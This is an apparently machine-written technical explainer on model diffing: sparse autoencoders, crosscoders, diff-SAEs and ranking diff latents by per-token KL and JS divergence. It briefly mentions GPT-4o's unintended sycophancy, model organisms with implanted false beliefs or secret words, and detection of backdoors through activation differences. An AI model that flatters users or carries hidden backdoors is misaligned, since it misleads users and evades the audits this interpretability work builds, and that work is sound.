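# Ranking diff latents by the tokens where two models' output distributions diverge most

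## Comparing two versions of a model and why the results need ranking

Model diffing is the study of what changed inside a neural network between two versions. The word comes from software, where a "diff" lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program, so that a reviewer can read only those. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) credits an OpenAI team with first posing the problem for neural networks in 2018. The hope was to make safety audits easier, because a company that had already examined one model could examine only the changes in its successor. *SAE on activation differences* (Aranguri, Drori and Nanda, 2025) gives a motivating case. OpenAI updated its chat model GPT-4o to improve its personality, and unexpectedly made it sycophantic to a worrying degree.

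Two versions of a language model can't be compared line by line, because a model consists of billions of numerical weights, and a list of the weights that changed during training would mean nothing to a reader. Researchers instead run the same text through both versions, record the internal activity, and train a much simpler network to break this activity into thousands of separate parts, called latents. Some latents correspond to something a person can name, such as refusal or false information. Someone then has to read the latents, but there are far too many to read them all.

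### Predictions, activations and latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it computes each vocabulary token's probability of coming next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, $p(\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)$. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

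A language model processes its input through a series of layers to produce a prediction. At every token position it carries a vector of $d$ numbers, called the residual-stream activation, and each layer adds something to it. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that is often used in this literature, has 26 layers and $d = 2{,}304$. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) take the vector from layer 13 because they expect the richest representations in the middle of the model.

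The 2,304 coordinates rarely mean anything one by one. The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has coordinates, each concept as a direction in the space, and the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network for pulling them apart again. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, who published a suite of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, class the method as unsupervised, which means that nobody specifies the concepts in advance. If $h(x)$ is the activation at a token $x$ (together with the text before it), the SAE computes

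$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,h(x)+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat h(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j+b,$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each index $j$ is one latent. A latent has an activation $f_j(x)$, which is zero or positive and varies from token to token, and a decoder vector $d_j$, which is a fixed direction in the model's activation space. The whole set of latents is the dictionary. Training minimises

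$$\|h(x)-\hat h(x)\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j(x)\,\|d_j\|.$$

The squared error falls as the copy of the activation becomes more accurate. The sum weighted by $\lambda$, known as an L1 penalty, raises the loss when latents are active, so most latents stay at zero on any given token. Many recent dictionaries replace the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps the largest activations in a batch of text and sets the others to zero. Under either method the copy is imperfect, and no latent accounts for the remainder, $h(x)-\hat h(x)$, which is called the reconstruction error.

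### The crosscoder

An SAE describes one model. Two SAEs, one for each version, would give two dictionaries with no guarantee that latent 500 in one has any counterpart in the other. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder to avoid this. It is in essence a single SAE on the activations of both models laid end to end. With $h^{\text{earlier}}$ and $h^{\text{later}}$ for the activations of the two versions on the same text, the encoder combines both vectors into one list of activations $f_j(x)$, and the decoder then has a separate vector for each model:

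$$\hat h^{\text{earlier}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{earlier}}+b^{\text{earlier}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{later}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{later}}+b^{\text{later}}.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other shows what the dictionary has to offer about the change:

$$\hat h^{\text{later}}(x)-\hat h^{\text{earlier}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,\big(d_j^{\text{later}}-d_j^{\text{earlier}}\big)+\big(b^{\text{later}}-b^{\text{earlier}}\big).$$

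A latent drops out of the sum if its decoder vectors are identical in the two models. It contributes if the vectors differ in length or direction. In the extreme case of a length difference, one vector is close to zero and the latent looks exclusive to one model. Lindsey and colleagues found both kinds of difference when they compared Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, with its base model. The two vectors were closely aligned in almost all shared latents, but in a few thousand their correlation was very low or even negative. The team suspects that the chat model uses old concepts in new ways in these cases, but did not investigate further.

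A crosscoder cannot give one latent two different activations on the same token, because $f_j(x)$ is a single number for both models. Suppose that both versions have a concept of refusing a request, and that the later one applies it to far more requests. The crosscoder needs a further latent to express this change, even though the concept is the same. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues roughly reproduced this situation with synthetic data, in which the models shared a pool of concepts that were active in both at once with varying probability. The concepts that were seldom active in both at once became exclusive latents, in matching numbers for the two models. So an exclusive latent does not necessarily represent a concept that the other model lacks.

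Crosscoders also favour latents that both models share. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that a shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty twice but also reduces the error twice, so its net benefit is double that of a latent that serves only one model. Dictionary space is scarce in practice, so training fills it first with what the two models share, which is a drawback in a tool for finding differences.

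### The diff-SAE

A diff-SAE gets rid of the common ground before training begins. Its input is the difference between the two activations, as in the formulation of Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*:

$$\Delta(x)=h^{\text{later}}(x)-h^{\text{earlier}}(x),\qquad f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,\Delta(x)+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat\Delta(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j+b.$$

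The rest is an ordinary SAE. The subtraction cancels whatever is equal in the two models, so the entire dictionary can represent what changed. This handles the refusal example because $\Delta(x)$ is small on requests that both models refuse in the same way and large on requests that only the later model refuses.

However, subtraction gives the same difference whether the later model gained a direction $v$ or the earlier model had $-v$ and lost it. An analyst therefore cannot tell an addition from a removal using the dictionary alone, and has to check the two models. A diff-SAE latent also has only one decoder vector, so there is no pair of lengths to compare.

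The coordinates of the two models must also correspond. That is a fair assumption for a model and its fine-tuned descendant, but it fails for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which Meta and Alibaba trained separately and which split text into different tokens. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared those two models with a crosscoder after aligning their tokens.

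Both architectures can miss differences between the models in two ways. The biases have no sparsity penalty, so they can absorb a shift that is the same on every token, and no ranking of latents will then reveal it. The reconstruction error can also be substantial. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations, leaving about 22% that no latent captures.

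### Which versions researchers compare

The usual pair is a base model and its chat version. A base model has learned to continue text, and its developers make the chat version by training it on conversations until it answers questions and declines some requests. Minder and colleagues compared these two versions of Gemma 2 2B. Such a pair differs in many ways at once. One lesson of the work by Aranguri and colleagues, according to a reply under their post, is that the difference between their two models was not localised enough, and that checkpoints closer together in training might work better.

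Narrow fine-tuning deliberately changes one thing about a model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) uses ten such models, including one with implanted false beliefs about baking cakes and one that hints at a secret word without revealing it. Researchers call these models "model organisms". They are useful for testing a method because researchers already know what the fine-tuning changed. If the method works on the baking model, a latent about baking should appear near the top of the list.

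The test may be too easy, though. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 model organisms and uses no dictionary. It runs 10,000 samples of ordinary text through both versions and averages the activation differences at each of the first five positions. Adding the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. When a plain average already reveals the change, finding it with a dictionary is only weak evidence that the dictionary works. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, which suggests that more realistic training would leave a fainter one.

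The third kind of comparison follows a single model through pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns from raw text. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used Pythia, a family of open models with 154 public snapshots. They chose 32 snapshots, from step 0 to step 143,000, and trained one crosscoder on all of them, giving each latent a separate decoder vector for each snapshot. Changes in the length of a latent's vector across snapshots show how a concept forms and sometimes fades. Most latents began to form around step 1,000, and most directions changed sharply at that point, ending up nearly at right angles to their old ones. A crosscoder can represent this change because each snapshot has its own decoder vectors. A diff-SAE trained on snapshots from before and after step 1,000 would probably do badly, because a concept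 that stayed the same but changed direction would appear as a large difference after subtraction.

### Too many latents to read

To learn what a latent represents, an analyst collects the passages on which it is most active and looks for what they have in common. For example, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, has a page for one of the 16,384 latents in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that draws on 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each. A language model wrote the latent's label, "terms related to differences and comparisons in data".

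This kind of label describes the text on which a latent is active, but it does not show that the latent affects the later model's behavior. To test that, researchers steer the model by adding the latent's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes, and they compare the answers with normal ones. This requires generating and grading a separate set of answers for each latent, often at several steering strengths.

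Even without steering, one person spending five minutes on each latent would need about 1,365 hours, or 34 working weeks, to get through a dictionary of 16,384. Automatic labelling greatly reduces this time but still leaves a list of 16,384 labels. Sparsity limits how many latents are active at once, but the crosscoder of Kissane and colleagues still averages 81 active latents per token, and a paragraph of text can activate many more, most of them unrelated to what changed between the models.

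Researchers therefore examine very few of the latents they train. For example, *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared pretraining checkpoints of three open models and annotated only the latents with the largest effect on a grammar task. The other studies limited their analysis in similar ways.

| Study | Models compared | Latents in the dictionary | Latents studied closely |
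|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 16,384 | A handful, from about 285 that looked specific to one model |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM | 16,384 | Top 10 per checkpoint for each task |
| Kassem and colleagues | Ten narrowly fine-tuned models and their originals | About 17,000 to 20,000 | Top 3 per model |
| Aranguri and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | About 18,000 | A few, each for a particular behaviour |
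| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model | 1 million | A few hand-picked examples |

In a large dictionary, keeping only the latents that look exclusive to one model still leaves too many to examine. Lindsey and colleagues found between four and five thousand for each model, most of which made no immediate sense to a reader. Anthropic, presenting the work of Jiralerspong and Bricken, warned that a single comparison can turn up thousands of unique latents, only a small fraction of which may correspond to a meaningful risk.

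The shortlist therefore has to come from a score that a computer can calculate for every latent without anyone reading them. Kassem and colleagues justify their three latents per model by noting that the effects of fine-tuning usually concentrate in one or two, which is reasonable for a model altered in one respect. But three latents are less than 0.02% of the dictionary. If the score ranks the important latent fortieth, the study will miss it, however good the dictionary is.

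One way to rank latents is to find the tokens where the two models' next-token distributions differ most, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, and put first the latents that are active on those tokens or that account for the difference. The other way uses only a crosscoder's weights and puts first the latents whose decoder vectors differ most in length between the two models.

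## Measuring where the two models' predictions diverge

The first step of the output-based ranking doesn't involve the dictionary. An analyst needs only the two models and some text, and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a set of texts, such as a thousand conversations.
2. Feed the same tokens to both models.
3. At every position, compute how far apart the two next-token distributions are.
4. Sort the positions by this number and keep the highest few hundred. These are the high-KL tokens.

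Both models have to process identical text. If each wrote its own answer, any difference in their predictions after the first differing word could come from the text rather than the training. The models also need the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because otherwise their distributions cover different vocabularies. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) states the same requirement for a related method, which looks for individual vocabulary tokens that fine-tuning made more likely.

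### One number per position

Write $x_{<t}$ for the text before position $t$. The per-token KL at $t$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}_t=\sum_{v} p^{\text{later}}(v\mid x_{<t})\,\ln\frac{p^{\text{later}}(v\mid x_{<t})}{p^{\text{earlier}}(v\mid x_{<t})},$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The fraction is the number of times more likely the later model makes $v$, and the factor in front gives more weight to tokens that the later model considers likely. The sum is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it has no upper limit. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat.

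Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the later model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, while the earlier model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The KL is then $0.9\ln 9+0.1\ln\frac19\approx 1.76$ nats.

In one example, Aranguri and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B on an answer that the chat model had written to an inappropriate request. One of the answer's high-KL tokens was "you". At that position, the base model assigned a probability of 0.99 to a quotation mark. When the base model continued from the quotation mark, it translated the phrase in the request 92% of the time, compared with 71% when it continued from "you". The choice of "you", seemingly a detail of phrasing, therefore contributed to the refusal.

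### Lining the scores up with the activations

The KL on "you" compares the predictions the two models made before processing "you". In activation dashboards, which show where a latent is active, the highlight on a token usually shows the activation after the model has processed that token, as Aranguri and colleagues warn in a footnote. The two displays are therefore one position apart, and it is easy to get the ranking wrong by overlooking this offset.

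To find the latents that could have contributed to the divergence on "you", the analyst has to look at the token before it. Earlier tokens can also contribute, because later layers draw on them through attention. Activations on "you" itself come too late to contribute, because the models have already made their predictions for that word. In code, a model's output at index $t$ is normally its prediction for the token at index $t+1$, so the divergence score computed from the outputs at index $t$ should be paired with the activations at index $t$. Attaching the score to the predicted token and then looking up the activations on that token gives the wrong pairing.

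An off-by-one error does the most damage at the start of an answer. Chat models mark the beginning of each turn with special template tokens, and they predict the first word of the answer at the last of these. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the latents exclusive to the chat model in their BatchTopK crosscoder are active mainly on template tokens. A table that is off by one position would give these latents no credit for the first word. In one experiment, Minder and colleagues gave a model the chat version's activations on template tokens only. This would have removed almost all of the KL on the first response token, so they excluded that token from their averages.

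### Direction of the comparison

KL divergence depends on which model comes first in the formula. Suppose the earlier model gives the word "Sorry" a probability of 0.001, the later model gives it 0.5, and a single other token takes the rest. The KL is 2.76 nats with the later model first and 0.69 with the earlier model first. These values swap if the probability of "Sorry" instead falls from 0.5 to 0.001. Putting the later model first therefore favours positions where it has gained a likely continuation, while the reverse order favours positions where it has lost one.

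Aranguri and colleagues put the base model first when they score latents. At the word "you", this gives nearly all the weight to the quotation mark, so the result depends on how unlikely the quotation mark is under the chat model. They also use the individual terms of the sum, in both directions, to list the vocabulary tokens that rose and fell most at a position. The token that rose most may not be the chat model's most likely next token. In one of their examples, the most likely next token was "me", but an exclamation mark had the largest increase by this measure.

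The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the choice of direction. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Jensen–Shannon divergence in a token-level study of reinforcement learning. The paper cites its symmetry, its upper limit of $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ nats, which stops extreme values from dominating an average, and the fact that it stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability. The "Sorry" example scores 0.21 in either direction.

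The upper limit on JS divergence affects how divergent positions are ranked more than whether they are found. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the other model reverses them, the KL divergence is 4.5 nats and the JS divergence is 0.64. With probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0001, the KL divergence roughly doubles to 9.2, but the JS divergence only rises to 0.69. Ranking by KL therefore favors positions where one model gives almost no probability to the other's top token, while JS scores most clear reversals about the same.

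### Who writes the text

Most of these studies use text that the later model wrote. Meng and colleagues treat such text as a reference path: the divergence at each position shows how the base model would have to change in order to follow it. There is also a mathematical reason to prefer it, which they prove as a lemma. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the two models' distributions over whole answers, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ their next-token distributions at position $t$. Then

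$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\big].$$

The per-token KL values add up, on average, to the divergence between whole answers if the model that wrote the text also comes first in the KL. This is the case when the later model writes the text and comes first. Aranguri and colleagues use text from the chat model but put the base model first. This still finds positions where the models disagree, but the sum of the values doesn't estimate the divergence between whole answers.

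Each source of text leaves something out. If the later model refuses a request in its first sentence, its text never reaches the instructions that the earlier model would have given, so it can't be used to compare how the two models predict those instructions. The earlier model's text contains the instructions but not the rest of the refusal. Corpus text favours neither model but may contain few of the situations where they behave differently. Kocher and colleagues found that ordinary web text was enough for their method on most of the models they studied. When a model's new behaviour depended on the language of the request, a multilingual corpus revealed more.

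The prompts matter as much as the writer. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) studied a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. Two automatic methods compared its answers with the original model's on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and both missed the assumption. A language model later judged only 57 of the prompts likely to bring it out, and even on those, fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user. A KL ranking uses probabilities instead of finished answers, so it might catch a weaker shift, but it too would have had few relevant positions to find on these prompts.

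### Full and truncated distributions

Anyone who has the weights of both models can compute the KL over the whole vocabulary. Providers of closed models usually reveal the log-probabilities of only the most likely tokens. Kempf and colleagues approximated the KL from the top 20 tokens. The formula uses each token's probability under both models, but a token in one model's list may be missing from the other's.

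One way around this is to choose a single list of tokens and rescale each model's probabilities on that list to sum to one. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) uses the fine-tuned model's ten highest-scoring tokens, to keep irrelevant words from distorting the comparison. But rescaling can hide a large difference. Suppose ten tokens have a combined probability of 99% in the later model and 1% in the earlier one, in the same proportions. After rescaling, the two distributions are identical and the KL is zero, even though the KL over the full vocabulary is at least 4.5 nats.

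Meng and colleagues keep only each model's most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 0.7, because they also generated the text from these truncated distributions. If both models give the same token a probability above 0.7, only that token remains and the divergence is exactly zero, even if one model gives it 0.99 and the other 0.75. When the team repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions, most positions still had almost no divergence. Truncation therefore appears to do little harm when looking for large changes, though it can remove moderate ones.

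KL is insensitive to unlikely tokens even when computed over the whole vocabulary. If the later model raises a word's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, that word adds less than 0.0005 nats to the KL. A model fine-tuned on cake recipes may slightly raise the probability of "cake" in texts unrelated to baking. Kocher and colleagues find such words by counting which ones repeatedly show the largest increases in logit, the raw score from which a model computes a probability. A KL cut-off misses these small shifts.

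### Correcting for uncertainty

Two models can diverge at a position where neither has a strong preference, such as the start of a sentence that could begin in many ways. *Nudging* (2024) compares base and chat-tuned versions of Llama 2 70B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 7B, and reports that the two versions disagree more often where the base model is uncertain. A list of positions sorted by divergence may therefore contain many where several continuations would have been acceptable.

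Kempf and colleagues correct for this with entropy, $H=-\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$, which is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Their score at position $i$ is

$$\text{score}^{(i)}=\frac{\mathrm{KL}^{(i)}}{H_1^{(i)}+H_2^{(i)}},$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the entropies of the two models' distributions. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each entropy is 0.325 nats, so the score is $1.76/0.65=2.70$. Now replace each of the two tokens with 50 equally likely alternatives that share its probability. Every ratio between the models is the same as before, so the KL is still 1.76. Each entropy has grown by $\ln 50\approx 3.9$, and the score falls to 0.21.

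The table adds two cases that show how the score behaves when both models are nearly certain.

| Probabilities in the two models | KL (nats) | $H_1+H_2$ (nats) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 against 0.1 / 0.9 | 1.76 | 0.65 | 2.70 |
| The same, with each token spread over 50 | 1.76 | 8.47 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 against 0.01 / 0.99 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 40.2 |
| 0.999 / 0.001 against 0.9999 / 0.0001 | 0.0014 | 0.0089 | 0.16 |

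Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the KL by about 2.6 and the score by about 15. The top of a normalised list will therefore be almost entirely fixed habits that differ between the models. In the last row, the two models agree on the next token at least 99.9% of the time, yet this position scores nearly as high as the one where a substantial change is spread over 50 alternatives. Requiring a minimum KL would exclude such positions.

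### Where the divergence concentrates

For chat-tuned models, much of the divergence comes early in the answer. Minder and colleagues measured it on 512 conversations with answers written by the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The average KL over the second to tenth tokens of the answer was more than three times the average over full answers. They passed the base model's layer-13 activations through the rest of the chat model and compared the result with the chat model's own output, rather than comparing the two original models directly. Still, they present the result as confirming one that Qi and colleagues published in 2024.

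*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) also found larger shifts early in the answer, and most of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as discourse markers, transitional words and safety disclaimers. At most positions, the base and chat-tuned models had the same first choice. Comparing first choices is cruder than measuring KL, because a token can remain the first choice while its probability changes a great deal. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) gives a similar example from a maths answer, in which a reasoning model and an ordinary one disagreed mostly on phrases that signal thinking, often at the start of a sentence. One model had 32 billion parameters and the other 1.5 billion, so some of the disagreement may come from size.

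Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers changes predictions at fewer positions. Meng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, with two models trained from it in this way using different recipes. One recipe, SimpleRL, restricts how far the model can move from its starting point, and the other, DAPO, allows larger changes. The team sampled 32 answers to each problem in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and computed the JS divergence at every position. It was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. In a 3,000-token answer, that leaves at most 60 positions to sort through for SimpleRL and about 500 for DAPO.

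The team compared the tokens at positions with a JS divergence above 0.1 with those at positions below 0.01. Function words, reasoning terms and fragments of equations were common in the high group, while numerals and operators dominated the low group. But the word alone predicts divergence poorly. "The" was among the most frequent words in the high group, yet the great majority of its occurrences had little divergence. An analyst would therefore learn very little from seeing "the" on a list of high-KL tokens without the preceding text.

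Average divergence was highest at the start of the answer and rose slightly again at the end, but it varied widely between answers. SimpleRL mostly diverged from the base model where the base model had been uncertain, whereas DAPO also overturned confident predictions. Entropy normalisation would rank many of SimpleRL's changes lower, even though they turn out to matter.

Meng and colleagues showed this by swapping tokens. They generated an answer with the base model, but took the next token from the trained model whenever the divergence exceeded a threshold. In the reverse experiment, they generated the answer with the trained model and took the tokens at divergent positions from the base model. The table gives the results for AIME 2024 and counts only swaps that changed the token.

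| Recipe | Model that writes most of the answer | JS threshold | Swapped tokens per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base | 0.03 | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained | 0.05 | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 0.08 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained | 0.06 | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

This result follows partly from the design. A text that uses the trained model's choice wherever the two models clearly differ must resemble what the trained model would have written, and the paper derives a bound to that effect. But the design does not guarantee that so few tokens would be enough. The experiment is the best evidence that positions of high divergence are worth studying, at least for this kind of training.

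The result is less encouraging for understanding the change by reading those positions, because the swapped tokens were mostly plausible in context and often interchangeable to a human reader. At positions above the 0.1 threshold, the trained model's top-ranked token was already among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Training mostly reordered tokens that were already likely, and the swaps affected accuracy through the text that followed them.

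Fine-tuning does not always produce sparse changes. When the same team trained Qwen2.5-32B to imitate 42,000 worked answers, the divergence was larger and extended across the whole answer. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports a similar contrast using a different measure, the base model's rank for each token the trained model chose. Imitation shifted many words related to content and presentation, while reinforcement learning shifted very few, mostly words for calculation and reasoning.

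The list of most divergent positions also depends on the stage of training. Meng and colleagues compared DAPO checkpoints of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the base model on a fixed set of answers from the final checkpoint. Divergence grew throughout training, fastest at the positions where it was already largest. Overlap with the final set of divergent positions grew gradually, then rose sharply near the end, so an early checkpoint would give a rather different list.

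### The fork-token experiment

Kempf and colleagues tested whether high-KL tokens can reveal differences in behaviour that a person would want to know about. They compared the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model from Google, with a preview from September 2025. One version answered the WildChat prompts, and both versions then processed the answers. The team computed the entropy-normalised score at each position from the top-20 log-probabilities and called the highest-scoring positions fork tokens.

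At each fork, the team gave both versions the user's prompt and the answer up to that point, then sampled 20 short continuations from each at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A language model then read the two sets and proposed hypotheses about how the versions differ.

The paper gives three examples. In the first, a user asks for the least-squares solution of a system of equations. All 20 continuations from the preview open the formula with two dollar signs, which set it on a separate line, and all 20 from the stable version use one, which keeps it within the text. In the second, a user wants a message for an anniversary, and the preview introduces its suggestions with Markdown headings while the stable version uses bold type, again 20 times out of 20. The third is about an Apple mouse that keeps disconnecting from a Linux computer. Both versions write a heading,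 but 18 of the stable version's 20 headings are nearly identical, while the preview's vary in wording. At the fork itself, the difference is only that the stable continuations shown in the paper put dashes before the heading and those from the preview do not.

These examples are typical. The method identified real disagreements, but most were about formatting or minor wording, and Kempf and colleagues report that it found nothing more interesting. They suggest that token-level methods may inherently struggle to produce abstract findings.

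The experiment is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it first appears, because formatting was a large part of what changed between the two versions. The team found tables in 13.9% of the preview's full answers and 0.7% of the stable version's, and LaTeX equations in 11.1% and 5.2%. Comparing whole answers also showed mainly formatting differences for this pair, although one method also picked up a more narrative style in the stable version. The score adds to the problem, because a choice that each version makes 20 times out of 20 has almost no entropy and so ranks at the top. A fairer test would use plain KL as well, on a pair of models with a known change in behaviour unrelated to layout.

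The result still matters for choosing latents. If most high-KL tokens are dollar signs and headings, then the latents active just before them, or those that account for the divergence there, will mostly concern layout. These latents may be genuine, but an analyst could still end up with a shortlist that covers only a few punctuation habits. Each occurrence counts separately, so a heading style that appears in hundreds of answers outweighs a change in medical advice that appears in three.

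The analyst can group the high-KL tokens by the two models' first choices, such as one dollar sign against two, and take only a few positions from each group. Limiting the number of positions per answer and treating the first ten tokens separately keeps long answers and openings from dominating the list. The analyst can also narrow the prompts. Aranguri and colleagues used small sets of prompts for a single kind of behaviour, such as playing a character or answering an impossible question, and added up the KL over whole responses instead of picking out the tokens where it was highest.

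## Scoring latents by their activity at high-KL tokens

The simplest way to use a list of high-KL tokens is to rank latents by how active they are at those tokens. This only requires running the text through the two models and the dictionary.

Published work on diff latents mostly ranks them in other ways. Aranguri and colleagues point out that many latents fire in any given context, so they directly estimate each one's effect on the divergence. Kassem and colleagues first select latents by decoder norm, then look at the text that most activates each one to check that its topic fits the fine-tuning. The two scores below are therefore illustrations, not established methods.

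### Two scores that can disagree

Let $f_j(t)$ be the activation of latent $j$ at the position from which both models predict token $t$, which is the token just before it. Let $T$ be the number of positions in the text and $H$ the set of high-KL tokens. Then

$$S_j=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}_t\,f_j(t),\qquad E_j=\frac{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t\in H}f_j(t)}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t f_j(t)}.$$

$S_j$ is the KL-weighted sum of the latent's activations. $E_j$ is the enrichment ratio, the latent's mean activation at high-KL tokens divided by its mean activation over all tokens. The table shows both scores for a five-token text whose last two tokens count as high-KL.

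| | Pos. 1 | Pos. 2 | Pos. 3 | Pos. 4 | Pos. 5 | KL-weighted sum | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.5 | 2.0 | | |
| Latent A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 17.75 | 1 |
| Latent B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2.5 |

Latent A is equally active whether or not the models disagree, but the KL-weighted sum still ranks it first. Enrichment ranks latent B first because B is active only where they disagree.

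Enrichment can rank rare latents highly by chance. Suppose the text has 100,000 positions and the top 1% count as high-KL. The highest possible enrichment is then 100, and a latent that fires only once has a 1% chance of reaching it by luck. If the dictionary contains 2,000 such latents, about 20 of them will tie for first place. Requiring a minimum number of activations removes most of these.

The KL-weighted sum also depends on an arbitrary scale. Doubling a latent's activations and halving its decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged but doubles the latent's score. Multiplying by the length of the decoder vector fixes this in a diff-SAE. In a crosscoder, the natural factor is the length of $d_j^{\text{later}}-d_j^{\text{earlier}}$, which also gives a score of zero to latents that contribute equally to both models. Enrichment doesn't depend on the scale, but it also ignores the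 decoder vectors, so a latent whose decoder vectors are identical in the two models can rank first. The analyst has to filter out such latents separately.

A compromise is to subtract the average KL, 0.71 in the example, from each position's KL before computing the weighted sum. Latent A then scores 0 and latent B scores 4.16. Latents that fire strongly and often still score higher, but being active everywhere no longer raises a latent's score.

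### Latents that are always on, or on together

Correcting for constant activity can remove real differences. If training gave the later model a new tone that it uses in every sentence, the latent for that tone might fire throughout every answer and get an enrichment close to 1. Minder and colleagues found that model-exclusive latents are often active on more tokens than shared ones, so penalising frequent latents may rank the ones that matter lower.

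But rewarding latents that fire often is risky too. In the crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained with an L1 penalty, apparently exclusive latents tended to be less exclusive the more often they fired. A latent counted as less exclusive the better it explained the crosscoder's reconstruction error in the base model, relative to the chat model, and this measure had a rank correlation of 0.83 with firing frequency. The researchers found no such correlation in their BatchTopK crosscoder, so a KL-weighted sum is a particularly poor choice for L1 crosscoders.

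Latents that fire together are harder to deal with, because no activity score can separate them. The BatchTopK crosscoder has one latent that fires on requests for harmful instructions and another that fires on sensitive content in general, and both fire when a user asks how to build a bomb. If the later model refuses and the earlier one doesn't, the divergence raises both latents' scores, even if only one of them contributed to it. More text helps only if it includes requests that activate one without the other.

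### Latents that respond to particular words

The published method most similar to the enrichment ratio comes from research on a single model. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that represent reasoning by comparing step-by-step answers with ordinary web text. They took each latent's highest activation in each 64-token passage and ranked the latents by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two sets' means divided by the pooled standard deviation. Ranking by how much more often a latent fired in one set than in the other gave similar results.

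The team then took the top 100 latents in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the words most associated with each latent into web text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the latents became more active. This count is lenient because it includes small effects and uses each latent's strongest response across several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of the latents showed large effects. For the latents that didn't respond, a language model wrote counterexamples: text without reasoning that activated the latent, and paraphrased reasoning that didn't. None of the 248 latents tested this way met the team's strict definition of a reasoning latent.

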